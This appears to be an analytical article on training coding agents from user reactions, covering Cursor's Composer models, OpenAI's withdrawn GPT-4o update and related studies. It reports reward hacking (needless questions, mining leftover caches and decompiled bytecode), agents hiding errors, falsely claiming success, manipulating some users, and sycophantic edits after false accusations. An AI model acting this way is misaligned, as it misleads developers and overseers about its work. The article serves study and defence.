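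With the penalty, the model attempts the 45% task and asks about the 30% one. The question is worthwhile if the answer raises the chance of success from 30% to, for example, 85%, because asking and then editing then earns −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5.

In this example, the model would keep making the edits that users were likely to keep. But Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a "quirk" in Composer's real reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and that editing rates would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable. They haven't published an explanation of the quirk or the new formula.

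This hack could also have improved one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, of which 40 have a 90% chance of producing an edit that the user keeps, 30 have a 45% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. If the agent edits every time, users keep an average of 58.5 edits, or 58.5%. If it edits only in the 40 easy cases, they keep an average of 36, or 90%. The published A/B results don't include how often the agent made edits, so they don't show whether some of the 2.28% increase came from attempting fewer difficult edits.

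### Simulated training in the later models

Cursor trained Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 mainly in simulated environments. For Composer 2, it first trained the model further on large amounts of code, then ran it in close copies of real Cursor sessions and rewarded code for being correct, concise and well engineered. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

Some simulated rewards cover behavior that would annoy a real user. For example, Composer 2 lost reward for creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. During training, the model also began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used only the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. Separate tests check how the model handles interruptions and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question, which is the opposite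 fault to Composer's needless questions.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using 25 times as many artificial tasks for the next model. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

This led to new reward hacks. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents. A model trained in simulation can't exploit users' reactions, but it can exploit whatever the simulation's builders left behind.

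Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 also addresses the credit assignment problem. Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls, which barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to give its next words the same probabilities without the hint as it does with the hint. This training applies only to that step, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole session.

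### What Cursor and SpaceX have disclosed since

Cursor began working with SpaceX in 2026 because it was short of computing power for training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers work with codebases, software tools and agents.

That is a very large use of customers' interactions, but it isn't necessarily reinforcement learning from their reactions. A model can learn from a recorded session by predicting what comes next, without anyone scoring whether the user was happy. Cursor describes its reinforcement learning as using difficult problems for which engineers specified how to verify a solution, and doesn't mention messages from dissatisfied users or kept edits.

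Cursor discloses in the same announcement that an earlier copy of its codebase was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data. CursorBench draws on the work of Cursor's engineers, so this gave the model an advantage on the benchmark, though Cursor doesn't know how large. Contamination also makes a benchmark less likely to show when a live training update has made the model worse. Cursor has removed the data for future models.

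Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions a longer period of reinforcement learning, with more weight on problems that take many hours, but doesn't mention users' responses. In the interview, a few weeks after Composer 2 came out, Cassano said that Cursor was using signals of whether users were "happy or sad" to update the live model every few hours. Neither Grok announcement makes clear whether Cursor also does this with the newer models.

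Cursor staff have also been concerned about which data could reach the company's new owner, SpaceX. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers had discovered a potential problem that summer, while Cursor was developing the personal agent Grok Bot and SpaceX was buying the company.

### Learning from what the user writes

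A user who replies "you should have stopped the total at zero" is expressing dissatisfaction and also telling the agent what to do differently. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to use both. Their system trains OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, while people are using it.

After each of the agent's turns, a judge model reads what happened next, which may be a reply from the user or the output of a program. It votes several times on whether the turn was good (1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a useful correction, the judge rewrites it as a short hint. The system then compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint, much as Composer 2.5's training does. For each likely next token, the basic signal is

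log *π*(token | situation and hint) − log *π*(token | situation)

In the shop example, the hint might be "never let the total fall below zero". It might raise the probability that the next token is `max`, the start of `max(0, total - discount)`, from 5% to 60%. The difference in log probability would then be log 12, or about 2.5, so training would make `max` more probable. Wang and colleagues cap the difference at 1 in their tests with OpenClaw because extreme values can make training unstable.

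They tested the system with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in their opening message. They counted training as successful once the model's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials.

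| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining rewards and hints worked better than using either alone. Hints are more informative than rewards, but many replies don't contain one. The quality of the hints also matters. With a larger model, choosing the hints closest to what the model was already likely to write gave an average of about 12 sessions, while choosing hints at random raised it to 16.

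Wang and colleagues also say their method learns faster than the two systems that store notes about the user and add them to the prompt. It does when the three users share a model. When each user has a separate model, the averages are practically equal, and the student's preference took 19.2 sessions to learn by training but 13.4 with Mem0. Notes seem to work about as well as training for learning one person's habits.

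These results are weak evidence about programmers. The tasks were school mathematics problems, and the preferences concerned style and length. A language model played the users, whereas Cursor trained on real people because users are difficult to simulate. A simulated user with one fixed preference is also much more consistent than a developer who changes their mind.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use because its training data were real conversations with chatbots. The method, reinforcement learning from human interaction, uses people's natural-language feedback and their long-term conversation history. It outperformed strong alternatives when the researchers measured results for individual users, and the feedback also improved performance on reasoning and other tasks. But the conversations came from a fixed dataset, so no users responded to the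 newly trained model. The researchers expect an online version to bring major further gains.

Judging each turn separately may also help with credit assignment when no user is involved. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents used tools to solve competition mathematics problems. Training on scores for each step as well as the final answer reached 0.25, compared with 0.19 for training on the final answer alone. Running the judge requires extra computing power.

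### Longer tasks and automatic approval

Users respond less often as agents work for longer. In an eight-hour day, a developer can respond up to 48 times if each task takes the agent ten minutes, but only twice if each takes four hours. Those less frequent responses may be clearer, as Jackson and colleagues expect, but each one also covers many more steps. On CursorBench 4.1, Grok 4.7 averages 110 steps per task at one of its higher effort settings.

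Longer tasks also fit badly into a five-hour cycle. If an agent works for six hours, Cursor will probably have replaced the checkpoint that started the task by the time the user sees the result. Cassano says Cursor has been trying to shorten the cycle to make training more stable, but will eventually have to lengthen it to accommodate longer tasks. With a 24-hour cycle, Cursor could update the model once a day instead of four times, and a fault like the needless questions would take longer to correct.

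Automatic approval removes another kind of user response. Many agents ask for permission before they run a terminal command, but users can let them run commands without asking. In a February 2026 post quoted on the link-sharing site Hatena Bookmark, Cursor's Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write that this makes agents much more powerful but also riskier. A mistaken agent can delete a database, release broken code or leak secrets.

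A user who refuses a command is objecting to one step, so the refusal largely avoids the credit assignment problem. If the agent tries to delete the shop's database to make a test pass, a refusal shows exactly what was wrong. With automatic approval, the command runs and the log contains no user decision about it. A company that counted the command as approved would be treating a setting the user chose weeks ago as a judgement on this step.

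The remaining refusals come from users who still check each command. These users are probably more cautious than average or work on more sensitive systems, so a model trained on their decisions could become too cautious for everyone else. But ignoring their decisions would discard some of the best evidence about dangerous commands.

Developers can also run several agents at once. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes parallel agents as central to the renamed product and argues that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development. A developer with five finished tasks to inspect may only glance at four of them before moving on to the next feature, and Cursor's measure would count moving on as satisfaction.

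Sparse feedback would make it harder for Cursor to tailor versions of Composer to particular organisations, which Jackson and colleagues are exploring. Live training makes such versions possible because it can use responses from just one organisation's users. A company with 200 developers who each respond to the agent 20 times a day would produce 4,000 responses a day. At that rate, it would take 35 working days to collect the 140,000 needed to detect a change as small as the 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. If longer tasks cut each developer's responses to two a day, it would take 350 working days.

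## Incentives to please the user

Training on users' reactions could make a model better at pleasing developers than at writing correct code. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Training makes a model do more of what users reward.
2. Users reward what they can see.
3. Users can't yet see some defects when the company assigns the reward.

If all three are true, training can favour code that looks right over code that is right.

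### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that training a model on user reactions produces more of them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Meta trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained the chatbot to raise that prediction along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, the version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them. Coding agents also respond to small details of the reward, as Composer's deliberately broken tool calls show.

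The second premise needs qualifying because developers run code as well as read it. A chatbot's false statement may never cause the user any trouble, and Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. A program that crashes is much harder to overlook. The premise therefore fits completions, which users judge in seconds, better than code from agents, which users often run before they reply.

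Some defects go unnoticed even then. In the earlier study of 44 professional developers, many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. An agent's user may also miss things that happened during the work, such as a failed command or a skipped test.

So the premises hold often enough to matter, but they show only that training *can* favour code that looks right. Whether it does depends partly on which improvements earn the most reward. We can compare them using the earlier formula for the acceptance rate, *ca* + (1 − *c*)*w*, where *a* and *w* are the rates at which users accept correct and wrong suggestions. If the share of correct suggestions (*c*) rises by one percentage point, the acceptance rate rises by *a* − *w* points. If *w* rises by one point, the acceptance rate rises by 1 − *c* points. The table applies this to models A and B. B's mistakes were harder to spot.

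| One-point rise in | Model A | Model B | Model A, if 95% of its suggestions were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions that are correct | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Share of wrong suggestions that users accept | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.05 |

The problem can reinforce itself. Once mistakes are as hard to spot as model B's, being right more often raises the reward only a quarter as much as it did for model A. If users accepted wrong suggestions as often as correct ones, being right more often wouldn't raise the reward at all. But a model that is usually right gains little when its few mistakes become harder to notice. The table omits how hard each improvement is to learn, which could matter more than any of these numbers.

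### When users see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person compares pairs of results and the model learns to produce the kind the person prefers. In the paper's setting, the person sees only part of what happened.

Let *G* be the true value of everything the agent did. The person sees a log, imagines the events that could have produced it, and averages their values according to how likely each seems. Call this judged value *H*. If *H* is higher than *G*, the person overestimates the work, and if it is lower, they underestimate it. On average, therefore,

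*H* = *G* + overestimate − underestimate

Ordinary RLHF raises the average of *H*. Suppose this produces a policy that looks best, while the truly best policy looks worse. The trained policy then has a higher *H* and a lower *G* than the truly best one. By the equation, people must overestimate the trained policy more, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation", underestimate it less, which they call "overjustification", or both. Neither term implies that the model intends anything.

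Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages away from the log. Suppose an agent fails to install the shop's payment library. The values below are invented.

| What the agent does | True value | What the user sees | Value the user assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the error in the log | −1 | An error | −1 |
| Hides the error | −2 | Nothing | −2*p* |

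Here *p* is the probability the user assigns to the possibility that a silent log means a hidden failure. The remaining probability is that the agent skipped the installation, which has a value of 0. If *p* is 20%, a silent log has an expected value of −0.4 to the user, so training favours hiding the error, although that is the worst outcome. Training stops favouring hidden errors only when *p* exceeds 50%.

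Too much suspicion from the user causes overjustification. For example, if a successful installation normally produces no message and the user suspects that the agent did nothing, the agent gets more reward for printing a long log, even though the user would rather not read it.

The theorem describes perfectly trained models with unlimited data, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a real product. Cursor also scores single interactions instead of asking users to compare pairs. But the same equation applies to any reward based on how good the work looks to the user. Lang and colleagues note that the gap disappears in one case, when the user knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because the user will then expect the hidden errors. Users have little chance to learn how a model behaves if it changes several times a day.

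### Experiments with evaluators and simulated users

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong programs more convincing. They used a code model with 7 billion weights and difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

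Ten students with Python experience then judged whether programs the model wrote before and after training were correct. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the higher approval rate wasn't due to less effort.

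The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. These programs tended to pass those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's program failed the first one.

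These numbers are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. But the 2024 experiment is weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice, and its programming reward was based on a limited set of tests chosen to imitate human approval.

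Carroll also co-led a separate experiment with simulated users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama 3, a small chat model from Meta, in repeated rounds. In each round, language models playing the users reacted to the current version's answers, and training made well-received answers more likely.

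The closest case to a coding agent was an assistant that tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool's output, and users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it hadn't tried to book, or questioned whether they should travel at all. A coding agent that reported passing tests after a failed test run would likewise be taking advantage of the user not seeing the output.

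The researchers also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In conversations resembling therapy, 2% of the simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The trained model learned to encourage these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A small minority was enough because the model could recognise these users from the conversation, and treating them differently raised its reward from them without lowering its reward from everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change.

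A coding agent could likewise learn to treat users who never read its code differently from those who do. None of the study's experiments tested this, and the simulated users were more uniform than real ones. The study is best read as proof that ordinary feedback training can produce such strategies, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### The evidence in coding assistants

The discussion so far combines at least five incentives to please the user into one, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

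| Incentive | Main evidence from coding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest short, obvious code | GitHub's account of the original Copilot | Reported by the maker of a deployed assistant |
| Avoid risky work | Composer's needless questions | Documented in a deployed assistant |
| Make errors hard to notice | Wen and colleagues' programming experiment | Shown in an experiment that critics dispute |
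| Agree with the user's plan | Tests of coding agents under pressure | Behaviour shown in experiments, but its link to user feedback only inferred |
| Encourage continued use | None | Only inferred |

Whether training favours short code depends on what the company measures. Acceptance rates favour short suggestions, while other rewards can favour padding, as happened with excess code comments at GitHub. Both biases are fairly easy to detect because anyone can measure the length of a suggestion.

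It is harder to tell whether deployed assistants have learned to make errors less noticeable, because the evidence would look like good code. Current agents do produce faulty code that looks good. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, edit or improve other agents. The coding agents could check their work on a few example cases, and the researchers then graded it on hidden ones. Recurring failures included code that fitted only the visible examples, programs that looked complete but had little working code, and unsupported claims that the job was finished. These failures could come from user feedback, from tests in simulated training that check too little, or from lack of skill, which can leave work unfinished without any incentive to hide it.

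### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they like to hear instead of what is true or useful. A coding agent can be sycophantic in its edits as well as its words.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested whether coding agents stop changing code when it no longer needs work. They gave OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code 60 Java programs that were already in good shape. A simulated novice then asked ten times in a row for more refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The novice never said what was wrong with the code. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, but across five models the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

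Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the 50 shorter programs, after about three turns on average. But it then complied with further requests, and its later edits totaled almost seven times the length of the original code. On the ten larger programs, the researchers report that Opus edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed.

That last figure may be too high. The researchers used a keyword detector to find such statements. Across all models it flagged about 600 turns, of which about 170 contained edits. The researchers counted those 170 turns as mistakes when calculating the detector's precision, but as contradictions when calculating how often agents contradicted themselves. Also, a developer who asks ten times for more refactoring may really want it. The study is good evidence that agents seldom refuse a pointless request, but weaker evidence that they act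 against their own judgement.

False accusations are a clearer test because complying with them does damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but a later message wrongly blames the agent for a fault. The agent can find records that support its work but cannot access the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

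The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code and counted a run as damaging if something that had worked stopped working. The share of damaging runs ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even after determining that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections.

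Neither study tested whether training on users' reactions caused this. It could have, since a user who gets the requested change is more likely to move on satisfied than one who gets an argument. But the software around the model also matters. With the same weights, Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Instructions can produce sycophancy too. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices correcting faulty machine-learning code, made one version of its assistant sycophantic with instructions to begin every response by fully affirming the user's query.

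### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented link between user feedback and sycophancy in a deployed product comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

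The release process also failed. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI used users' approval as a training reward and again as a release test, so the test was likely to favour the behaviour the reward had encouraged. A company that trains a code completion model on acceptances and then releases it because acceptances rose has the same problem.

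ChatGPT's flattery is a weaker guide to the size of the problem in coding assistants. Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings deliberately, while coding assistants rely mostly on implicit feedback. Users can enjoy flattery throughout a conversation, but faulty code often fails when someone runs it. However, ChatGPT's flattery was visible in its answers, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. If a coding model learned to leave out a check for an empty shopping basket, the omission might take longer to notice.

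### Keeping the code and keeping the customer

Code retention and user retention can move in opposite directions. A developer may keep all of an agent's code but cancel the subscription because the project is finished, while another may delete half the code and keep paying. In METR's early-2025 trial, most developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

A reward for user retention would encourage good work, because people stop using bad tools. But it could also favour an agent that patches each symptom of a bug over one that removes the cause, since the user would return when the next symptom appeared. It might also favour code that only the agent can easily maintain. These incentives are plausible but only inferred.

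Cursor says it bases Tab's reward on acceptances and rejections, and Composer's on users' responses in general and the edits the model makes. Cursor, GitHub and Augment don't mention user retention in their accounts of training, but they could still reward it, because they publish only part of their reward functions.

Meta trained its chatbot on Love reactions, which Han and colleagues chose partly because they were correlated with user retention. When a new user gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the chatbot's answers on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The paper lists retention itself as something to explore later.

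The link between hearts and user loyalty was only a correlation. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so the chatbot trained most heavily on hearts began to say goodbye too early. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said farewell in every turn. It also ended its answers with a follow-up question about half as often.

Training directly on user retention would be difficult. A developer who uses an agent 20 times a day makes about 400 requests in a month but only one decision to renew, so credit assignment would be far harder than for a single session. Han and colleagues also warn that such long-term signals can be hard to predict from individual answers. Retention is much easier to use in a release test, which only has to compare how many customers stay.

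### Cursor's reply

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they also argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are "less forgiving" because they are trying to get something done, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report that engineers can use to fix the training. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

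That last statement is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether its condition holds. The condition is most plausible for failures that users notice and react to before Cursor assigns the reward, usually within an hour. If an agent crashes the checkout or ignores the request, the user complains, and training makes that behaviour less likely. Training on live users has an advantage over training in a simulation here, because the simulation's builders may not have thought to test for the failure.

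Users are much less likely to notice a security hole or a mistake in a rarely used part of the program than an obvious bug. If the user keeps the code, asks for the next feature and never reports the fault, the reward is likely to be high. Live training then has the same weakness that Jackson and colleagues attribute to simulation: the model gets a higher score, and the score doesn't reveal the fault.

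Cursor's own examples also suggest that engineers can discover a hack without hearing from angry users. Its engineers caught the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, which was not part of the reward and whose normal level they knew. A hack can work as a bug report only if someone has a measure like this. The editing rate is easy to track, but there is no automatic count of bugs that users haven't noticed.

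"What users want" is also ambiguous. The developer wants a working discount function this afternoon and wants the shop not to lose money next month. Users' responses within an hour measure the first wish much better than the second.

### Remedies

One remedy is to delay the reward until more of the consequences are visible. If users of model B caught half of the mistakes they now accept before the company assigned the reward, the share of wrong suggestions that earned a reward would fall from 35% to 17.5%. A one-point rise in correctness would then raise the reward by 0.225 points instead of 0.05. Correctness would again have a large effect on the reward, but the company would have to wait longer for each label.

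*RLHS* (2025) tests avoiding the wait by simulating the consequences and showing them to evaluators before they give feedback. In three tasks where an AI gave people advice, training on this kind of hindsight produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. This held in both simulations and experiments with people. None of the tasks involved programming. For code, the equivalent might be showing the developer what happens when a customer opens an empty basket. That would help only if the simulation included the case the developer had overlooked.

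Another remedy is a blind audit, in which experts check a random sample of accepted code without knowing which model wrote it. The company would then compare the share of correct code from each model. In the earlier example, 82% of the code accepted from model A was correct, compared with 73% for model B. With about 150 audited suggestions from each model, that difference would be twice its standard error. Auditing that many is practical for short completions, but much less so for an agent's work on a dozen files.

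The closest evidence is a METR study in which project maintainers reviewed changes without knowing which ones AI had written. They would have refused about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. This shows that blind reviewers can find problems that automatic tests miss, but not that audits lead to better models. A model trained to satisfy auditors could also learn to make the mistakes they miss, which is a reason to use audits in release tests but not in the reward.

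Companies can also combine users' reactions with automatic tests. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained their model on the full set of tests instead of the two easiest. It wrote more correct programs, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The doubts about their code also weaken this result, but it fits the rest of the argument, since thorough tests leave fewer defects undetected.

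How the company combines the signals matters. Meta added its scores together, and the helpfulness score fell by 4% with a small weight on Love reactions and by 16% with a larger one. OpenAI's new reward based on thumbs ratings also seems to have weakened the influence of its main reward. Adding scores can fail even when one of them measures whether the code works. Suppose a program earns 1 if the user accepts it and another 0.5 if it passes the tests. An accepted program that fails the tests then scores higher than a rejected program that passes them.

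| | Chance that the user accepts | Passes the tests? | Average reward if the scores are added | Average reward if acceptance counts only after the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive but faulty program | 90% | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correct but plain program | 30% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Adding the scores favours the faulty program, while rewarding user approval only when a program passes the tests favours the correct one. Han and colleagues suggest a similar condition for chat, counting a Love reaction only if the answer is also helpful, but they hadn't tried it. For code, the method would depend on the quality of the tests, because a faulty program that passed them would still earn the full reward for pleasing the user.

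Filtering the training data does not reliably prevent harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Mixing in general safety training didn't help much either, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

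The company can record the agent's whole session, including failed commands and errors hidden from the user, so it can penalise a false report of success even if the user was happy with it. Lang and colleagues instead tried a training method that takes into account what the person could and couldn't see. In small simulated examples, it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The method also requires the company to know what users believe about the parts they can't see.

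Some protection is possible without changing the model. Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work unless they had new evidence they could check. For the two models tested, this reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. Software that blocked irreversible commands when the agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation reduced it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the results don't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.
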